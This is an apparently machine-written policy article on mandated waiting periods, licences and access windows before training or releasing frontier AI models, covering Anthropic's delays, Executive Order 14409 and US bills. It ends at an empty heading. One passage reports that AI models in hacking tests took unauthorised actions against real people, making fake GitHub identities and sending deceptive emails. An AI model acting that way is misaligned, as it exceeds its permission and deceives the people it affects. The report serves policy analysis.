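# Mandated Waiting Periods Before Training or Releasing a Successor Frontier AI Model

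## What a mandated waiting period is, and the release cycle it would interrupt

A mandated waiting period is a legal rule that keeps an AI developer from training or releasing a more capable model until an authority gives permission, a set number of days passes, or a scheduled date arrives. Such rules concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. A successor model is one more capable than its developer's last, and the wait before training or releasing it is called a hold.

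The clearest example of what a hold requires of a company is one that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, imposed on itself. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and pretraining will now begin in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Meanwhile, more than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities teams to work on security, monitoring and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Smaller research projects will continue, and existing models will stay on sale. Anthropic will extend the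 delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January.

The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests, and had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while testing continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on later ones.

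All of this is voluntary, so Anthropic can drop it at any time. A mandate would take that decision away from the company, and Amodei wants one. He proposes that Congress give the government power to block releases, training runs and internal use. He also proposes a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors.

The idea predates the current models. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, urged laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Proposals for licences came the same year. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI, and suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations. The Future of Life Institute (2023)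 then proposed requiring two approvals for the largest models. The authority with jurisdiction over the laboratory would approve the safety plan, and the authorities wherever people could use the model would give the second approval.

### Where a hold can fall

Developers first pretrain a frontier model, then train it further to shape how it behaves. They then test it, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm. The developer's own staff then start to use the model, often to write code and run experiments for the next one. The developer may next release it to a small, selected group, and later releases it to anyone who wants to pay. These stages overlap a good deal. For example, testing continued while Anthropic's staff were already using the model whose internal deployment the company limited.

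A hold can come before any of these steps, and people confuse the different holds. Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The pause on general release was a separate measure with no stated length. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

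A hold before release, unlike one before training, applies to a finished model, so testers can examine the model itself while customers wait for it. But unless the rule also covers internal use, the developer's staff can keep using the model, including to help build its successor. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts internal use as deployment because there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous capability levels inside a company before any outsider has access.

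A hold before training leaves no finished model unused. Customers keep the current model, and researchers get more time to study it before anyone builds the next. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* has this extra study time as its stated purpose, and proposes stopping training runs of one size until researchers have built tests based on models of the next size down. The drawback is that the regulator has no new model to examine and must rely on the developer's plans and on predictions about what the training run will produce.

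Anthropic's 14-day rule, another variant, lets a finished model go on sale but keeps it out of research on the next one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine, for AI research and development. The group expects that the public would then often get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it, which reverses the usual order.

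Eli Lifland of the same group estimates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they set a single delay against a standing rule, which isn't quite a fair comparison. Lifland also suspects that the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. Still, the 14-day wait is a third as long and has several times the estimated effect, so the length of a hold says little about its effect unless one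 also knows which step it blocks.

### Four choices every rule has to make

Whoever drafts a mandated waiting period has to decide what triggers it, when it starts, how long it lasts and what happens when it ends. These decisions distinguish the three main forms of waiting period from one another and from two measures that people often confuse with them.

| | Trigger | Clock starts | Length | What ends it |
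|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval review** | A planned training run or release above some threshold | When the developer applies | As long as the authority takes, unless the law sets a limit | Permission |
| **Access window** | A model above some threshold that is nearly ready for release | When reviewers get access | A fixed number of days | The last day, unless reviewers can also block |
| **Scheduled interval** | The next generation or size of model | At a date tied to the previous generation | Set in advance, often in months | The scheduled date |
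| **Indefinite moratorium** | Any model above the line | When the ban takes effect | No limit | A new political decision |
| **Power to withdraw** | Evidence that a particular model is dangerous | After release | Depends on the order | A court or the agency lifts the order |

What triggers a waiting period depends on whether it falls before training or before release. A rule that applies before training can use only information available in advance, usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists as an advantage of compute that developers can estimate it before training begins. A rule that applies before release can use a capability test, because there is a model to test. The US government uses one under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*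 (2026), in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

A hold can shift by weeks depending on which release date it is measured from. The order sets up a voluntary access window of up to 30 days before developers release a model "to other trusted partners". O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, described the 30 days as coming before public release. Those dates differ when a model is released in stages. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of approved customers in June 2026, it expected broader availability to take some weeks more.

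The reviewers' power depends on what happens when the waiting period ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that requires an evaluation before release but doesn't let the evaluator block the model, so the developer may release it once a deadline passes. The institute points out that this requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the evaluating agency has enough staff to finish in time. If release instead requires the agency's approval, a slow review prolongs the developer's wait.

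Real proposals mix the forms. *Rolling Thresholds* mainly uses a scheduled interval. The regulator raises the maximum size of a training run on January 1, and models that pass evaluation go on sale on December 31. But if no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase, which adds an approval review at the end of the interval. Amodei proposes a fixed period of 60 to 90 days that an agency could lengthen substantially.

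An indefinite moratorium differs from all of these because it has no specified conditions for ending. Amodei, who favours holds, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But an approval review that no model can pass is also a moratorium in practice. One reader of *Rolling Thresholds* objected that a regulator would end up imposing one as models approached superintelligence, because every model would be at least somewhat dangerous.

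A power to withdraw a model is used in response to evidence about that model, while a hold applies to every model above the threshold, with no evidence against any of them. ARI's blueprint would let officials halt a model's development or recall it from service in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Something like a withdrawal happened in June 2026, when Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals. A recall comes too late for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, so only a hold before release would help.

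A government can also impose a hold without publicly settling any of the four choices. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer in that position cannot plan around the wait, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government or the company caused a given delay.

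### What counts as a successor

A hold on successors needs a test for telling a successor from a mere update, and the obvious tests fail on ordinary cases.

In November 2026 Anthropic moved Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from version 5.1 to 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. A waiting period that applied only to major version numbers would exempt this release, and would let whoever picks the names decide which models are covered. A product can also become more dangerous without new training. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic removed those safeguards, the public would get a more dangerous product even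 though the model had not changed.

A waiting period for new models has to specify how much fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model for some purpose, makes a model new. Under the final text of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30 percent of the 10²⁶ operations set for an original model. A version that missed either threshold would legally have remained the old model, however much it had improved. Anderljung and colleagues instead apply the test to the original model, counting a general-purpose model as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk, even in a single narrow domain.

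The hardest case is a model that improves without further training. Many current models give better answers when they get more computing time per answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. With enough computing time, a model below a training threshold might perform like one above it. This would not appear in the training records, so a revised threshold would have to depend on how people use the model as well as on how the developer made it. *Rolling Thresholds* lists the problem among its open questions.

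A definition based on measured capability can handle all three cases, at least in principle. Amodei's wording, a model with "significantly greater capabilities", is an example. Someone then has to decide what "significantly" means, which affects how much the rule would slow AI development. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait before research use would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but this assumes, generously by Lifland's own account, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If the rule covered only large jumps in capability, the delay would presumably be shorter.

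### The pace of releases in 2026

How much a hold would interrupt depends on how often new models come out. Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, then released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, as Fortune reported that day in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Version 5.1 of both followed 84 days later, on September 1, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and version 5.2 came 69 days after that, on November 9. In between, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model with restricted access, in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. In early June, R&D World (2026) cited a tracker showing a median of 49 days between a leading laboratory's frontier releases so far that year, compared with about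 170 in 2023.

The effect of a hold depends heavily on where in the cycle it falls. Suppose a law imposed a 30-day access window before every release, and the developer kept training the next model in the meantime. Each model would reach the public 30 days later than it otherwise would, but the gap between models would still be 49 days. A 90-day window would not change that gap either, though the developer would at any moment have one or two finished models that the public did not. A minimum of 90 days between generations, by contrast, would cut the number of new models from about seven a year to four.

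How often a waiting period would have applied to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos line in 2026 also depends on how the rule defines a successor. A rule covering every update would have applied in June, September and November, while one covering only new whole-number versions would have applied once, in June.

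## Licences and approval reviews

People usually call the permission granted by an approval review a licence. It can apply to a company or to a single model. A company with a developer's licence waits once and can then train and sell as many models as the licence covers, while a company that needs a licence for each model waits again for every successor.

### How a review would run

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for licensing each model, adapted from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A developer that plans a training run above a large compute threshold applies for a training authorisation. In the application, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow during the run, and verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training can't start until the regulator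 grants the authorisation.

While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator and the developer draw up two documents. The certification basis lists every requirement the model must meet before the developer can legally deploy it. The certification plan pairs each requirement with experiments that would show the model meets it. Once training ends, they work through the experiments and check the results against the requirements. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions of legal use and comes with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

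If both sides agree on the tests during training, the wait after training lasts only as long as the experiments. They also commit to a standard before either knows how the model will score.

Anderljung and colleagues, whose 2023 paper brought licensing into the policy debate, describe possible decisions ranging from unrestricted deployment to none at all. They expect that the right decision will often lie in between, such as allowing deployment after further training to make the model refuse risky instructions.

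The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covers appeals in more detail. A new office in the Commerce Department would have 90 days to review a model. If it prohibited deployment, it would have to explain why and give technical feedback. The developer could then submit new material for a second review of up to 90 days, and could ask the Secretary of Commerce to overturn the decision, which could take another 90 days. A developer that used every remedy in turn might wait nine months. At the early-2026 median of 49 days between releases, it would by then have about five newer models ready, so the appeal would be of little use unless those models faced the same objection.

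### Why license training as well as release

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards.

A licence required only for release works best against misuse by customers. It protects much less against theft, because a thief can take a finished model while it waits for approval, and not at all against a capability that does its damage inside the laboratory. *Certified Safe* likewise concludes that any regulation should cover every stage from early development through use after release.

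The 2023 paper is more tentative about licensing than its reputation suggests. It presents licences as one way to enforce standards and a supervisory authority that punishes violations as another. It warns that a badly balanced scheme could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with the technology, and it says its own definition of a frontier model isn't precise enough to put in a law.

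*Certified Safe* names five obstacles, including that a developer might use a model internally without permission, that a compute threshold might catch safe models, and that the process might burden American companies enough to slow innovation. These are serious but ordinary administrative problems. Better tracking of compute, protection for whistleblowers and a better filter than compute would all help.

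Writing the certification basis is harder. Somebody has to list specific requirements that together guarantee a model is ready for use, then devise an experiment that reliably demonstrates each one. Aircraft regulators can do this because engineers have spent a century learning how aircraft fail. In its June 2026 analysis of OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to measure loss of control or the speed at which AI improves AI, or even hacking or help with weapons. Two years after *Certified Safe* urgently recommended better evaluations, nobody knows how to write the list of requirements for AI models. A regulator could either refuse every model or approve models on tests it knows to be incomplete.

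### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

How much an approval review slows an industry depends on who has the burden of proof and what happens if the regulator does not respond.

American drug law has at times let companies sell a new drug if the regulator did not respond, and at other times forbidden it. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The 1938 law that followed required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling.

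The thalidomide case showed the weakness of that rule. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the American application, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. A busier or less stubborn reviewer would have let it through. Amendments in 1962 gave the agency 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety. They also required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold, so a missed deadline no longer allows a drug onto the market.

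An aircraft manufacturer likewise gets no certificate for a new design until it has shown, to the FAA's satisfaction, that the design complies with the certification basis. *Certified Safe* credits this process with a record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, across more than ten million flights a year. But that count excludes the 346 people who died on two foreign airlines' Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified that design after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees.

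Nuclear power is the closest precedent for licensing both training and release, because US regulators traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The applicant bears the burden of proof and can't proceed without approval. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. If the commission misses the limit, the fees it can charge are capped. The reactor still can't run without a licence, so the order presses the commission to decide faster without letting an unreviewed plant open.

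That is a useful model for AI, where the usual choice is between a deadline after which the product can be released and no deadline. The analogy with these industries is limited, though. A year of review takes up a small part of the working life of a drug or an aircraft design, which may sell for decades, but a frontier model's successor may arrive within two months.

### China's filing rule

China already requires something close to approval before public release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a chatbot can't open to the Chinese public until its filing goes through, so a company that gets no reply can't release.

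A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When tested on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". The tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, and companies can run them far more quickly than they can search for unknown dangerous capabilities.

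In the best-known case, Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the public on August 31, when the first group of services cleared. Most of those five and a half months passed before the measures took effect, so Baidu was mostly waiting for them to come into force. The measures set no deadline for the regulator's decision. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The regulator could therefore handle a large volume, but these figures don't show how long any one company waited.

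The measures also don't cover much of the release cycle. They exempt research, internal use and services that companies don't offer to the public in China, and they don't require permission to train. A Chinese laboratory can therefore build its next model, and use it in its own research, while the current one is awaiting approval. The Chinese experience is decent evidence that a government can run approval before release across a whole industry, but much weaker evidence that anyone can do so for catastrophic risks.

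### What the American proposals would allow

Most of the American bills that people call licensing bills make developers disclose or test something and then let the government intervene, but they don't require a licence.

In early December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff put forward the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and says it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

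The 2024 Senate bill is the next closest. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and hacking. Before deployment, a developer would have to run the new office's standard evaluation and submit the results. The office could then review the model and prohibit deployment if the developer hadn't done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could face ten years in prison.

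The office "may" review a model, so it could also let one pass without review. The bill bars the release only of models that the office has already prohibited. Nothing in it expressly stops a developer from releasing a model the day after giving notice, with 89 days of review left. The Secretary of Commerce could close that gap through regulations on timelines, which the bill allows, so whether the bill creates a waiting period would depend on those regulations. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

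A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require a developer to give detailed information about an advanced system, including its data, trained weights and architecture, to an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy before deployment. The developer could deploy the system once it had submitted this information, without waiting for anyone to review it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive commentary, points out that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill mentions licensing only as one option for permanent oversight that the department might recommend to Congress within 360 days. Nationalisation is another option.

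The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, relies on private inspectors and emergency orders. A large developer would have to register, pay a fee and publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor that the government licenses. The auditor would report at least every six months, so at the 2026 pace a developer could release three models between reports.

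An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, and a model would go ahead by default. Trahan's revised version of the bill has the same general structure but, as Hashim and colleagues note, would no longer override stronger state laws.

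Separate Senate negotiations have produced no published text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a legal duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. This would shift some of the burden to the developer, but only after the government asked. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29.

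The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June gives lawmakers a set of options. An agency could seek fines, bans on further deployments or limits on existing models if a developer skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed a model that the evaluator or the developer had found dangerous. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, and another would require it to go to court for any remedy.

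A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, took one of the more cautious of those options. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk at the same level as in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why even that would be hard. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The bill would tell the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of letting it go ahead. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected. Six weeks later, Amodei was asking Congress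 for waiting periods and for power over training runs.

| Proposal | Developer's duty before release | Government's power | If the government does nothing | Status, December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act** | Get approval | Refuse approval | The model waits | Before Congress |
| **2024 Senate bill** | Run a standard evaluation and give notice | Review within 90 days and prohibit | The developer can release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
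| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | Disclose data, weights and architecture | Evaluate and advise Congress | The developer can release | Not enacted |
| **FRONTIER Act, July text** | Register and publish a report | Issue temporary emergency orders | The developer can release | Trahan has revised it |
| **Senate draft** | Design to prevent catastrophe | Block certain models | Probably the developer can release | No text; talks stalled in September |
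| **Anthropic's framework** | Test and publish the results | Act on listed violations | The developer can release | A proposal to lawmakers |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Undergo outside evaluation | Ask a court to block | The developer can release | Anthropic has promised revisions |

None of these is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

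### Slow, political or captured

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a review should be mandatory and that a model which fails should stay off the market. Sexton's main argument is that the government already decides which models people can use, and does it badly. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without saying what had changed, and it took no such step against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. Under a statutory review, all developers would at least face the same questions.

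Sexton also argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear energy before they reach the public, but this is wrong about cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government steps in later through investigations and recalls, which looks more like the FRONTIER Act than licensing.

The most practical worry is that reviews would be too slow. Sexton concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to review products, while new AI models arrive every few months. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released a model every 49 days, a regulator would receive about 37 applications a year. If every review took 90 days, about nine would be under way at any time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million, or about $400,000 for each of the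 37 reviews if it did nothing else. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which would raise that to $2.7 million. More money won't produce test methods that don't yet exist, but without it, staff shortages would make the waits under a licensing law longer.

Politically motivated delays are harder to fix with money. An administration that dislikes a company could keep delaying its application without ever issuing an order that a court could review. The FRONTIER Act instead gives officials a power to intervene, which has the advantage that they must act openly and give reasons when they use it. The July text also made the Act's emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still get around that limit by giving a different reason. For example, the June action against Fable 5 took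 the form of an export control.

Politics has influenced releases even though the law doesn't require a licence. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the administration's June interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI as a de facto licensing scheme, and recommends a fair and clearly defined procedure instead. A licence would probably leave less room for favouritism than exists now if the agency had to publish its criteria, give written reasons and meet a binding deadline, but without these requirements it would make the present arrangement permanent.

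The third worry is capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the regulator's rules. In one version, large laboratories want strict rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that accusation when Amodei called for blocking powers in June. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and evaluations before release to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. It adds that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whichever company knows most about the technology.

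Anthropic used its influence in Congress to propose weaker enforcement in the leaked bill, which would let evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects such auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic itself had warned about this "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, and suggested rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random. Sexton points out that even a licensed auditor has a reason to please the laboratory that pays it. This is an argument for government testing, at least at first. ARI and the Institute for Security and Technology both lean that way while there are so few laboratories to test.

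Size thresholds can protect start-ups from some of the cost. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly outside audit only of developers that, over three years, had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The government-licensed auditors would audit only the largest companies, which meet much higher thresholds, so a newcomer would take on the costs in stages. A licensing rule for each dangerous model can't include the same exception, because the risk depends on what the model can do, not on how much its developer earns.

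## Fixed access windows before release

Under an access window, the developer gives reviewers the model to test and can release it when the window ends, whatever the tests found. A government that wants to stop the release has to use a separate power, such as a court order or an export control. This makes an access window weaker than even the American drug law of 1938, which let the regulator refuse a drug within 60 days.

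Reviewers without a veto can still affect a release. A developer that hears about a serious flaw in the second week of the window will often prefer to fix it, if only to avoid blame later. Officials who find something alarming also have time to go to court before the model is released. There is little time for either if reviewers find the problem on the last day.

An access window can delay a release by less than its full length. A 30-day window might add only a few days, or none, if reviewers work alongside the developer's own testers, but it adds the full 30 if they wait for the finished model. In that case, at the early-2026 median of 49 days between releases, a leading laboratory would have a finished model waiting about 43 percent of the time under a 21-day window, 61 percent under a 30-day window and 92 percent under a 45-day window. American officials and legislators proposed all three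 lengths in 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary window of US government access before release. The text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that the people who defend critical infrastructure get early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version of the order had allowed the government 90 days.

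Developers don't have to do any of this. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still comply with the order. Because the classified benchmark measures only hacking ability, the order wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. Beyond that test, the order doesn't specify what reviewers should look for, when they should report, or what should happen if they find a problem. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if a review overran.

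Many reports besides O'Brien's wrongly counted the access window back from public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* said developers would give access 30 days before public release, which also turned the maximum into a fixed period. Forlini (2026) also counted from public release in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The word "other" in the order's phrase suggests that the government is the first of the trusted partners.

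OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how much it can matter which release the 30 days are counted from. A small group of approved customers got the model on June 26, and its public debut followed on July 9. Counting back from the public debut, the government's access would have started as early as June 9. The order's actual wording counts back from the approved customers' access, so the government could have had the model from May 27, 43 days before the public did.

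Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits. The clause only stops officials from citing this part of the order as their authority. It doesn't stop them from requiring a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical commentary from a free-market think tank, describes the clause as a bar on any such requirement, which is too broad a reading.

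The window was voluntary, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. It also said the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

### The August framework and the September accord

Officials finished the framework in August and kept it private, although they did not have to. As Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. The public knows about the framework's terms only through people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with the companies on August 4.

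According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewers from several parts of the administration would share the work, and the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

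Asking for nearly finished models lets reviewers test what customers will get, including safeguards that an early version might lack. But it also pushes the access window to the end of the developer's schedule, where it adds the most delay and leaves the least time to fix problems.

The security terms seem sensible, because testing a dangerous model can do harm. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that during hacking tests in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, as a reviewer might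 well do during an access window.

A reported limit on employee access could matter more than the 30 days. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the window would also restrict internal use, which most rules about release don't cover. A laboratory that couldn't use its new model for a month would lose a month of that model's help with the next one. But the limit may instead apply to government officials, since the order requires protection against insider risk when the government gets access. Without the framework's text, nobody outside the meetings can tell whether it pauses research use or only keeps officials from taking the weights.

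The framework excludes open-weight models and doesn't restrict them after release. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because open-weight models can't be recalled once they are released. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American framework would probably not have reached those companies anyway, but it could have covered American open-weight developers. Those developers aren't sure whether the exclusion helps them, because it spares them a review but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

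People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in an X post, quoted by Forlini, that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of R Street, who wants less regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. The order lets a developer ask privately whether its model counts, which partly addresses the complaint. But companies that weren't at the meetings don't know what they would be volunteering for, and outsiders can't check whether the reviewers treat all developers alike.

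The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, is public but adds no requirements to the access window. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. None of these layers involves giving the government access to a model or waiting before release.

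Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open turning it into law later. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An outside auditor might find the same flaws as a government reviewer, and could keep looking after release, but a company can satisfy the accord without giving the auditor a set number of days with a new model.

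### Making the window compulsory

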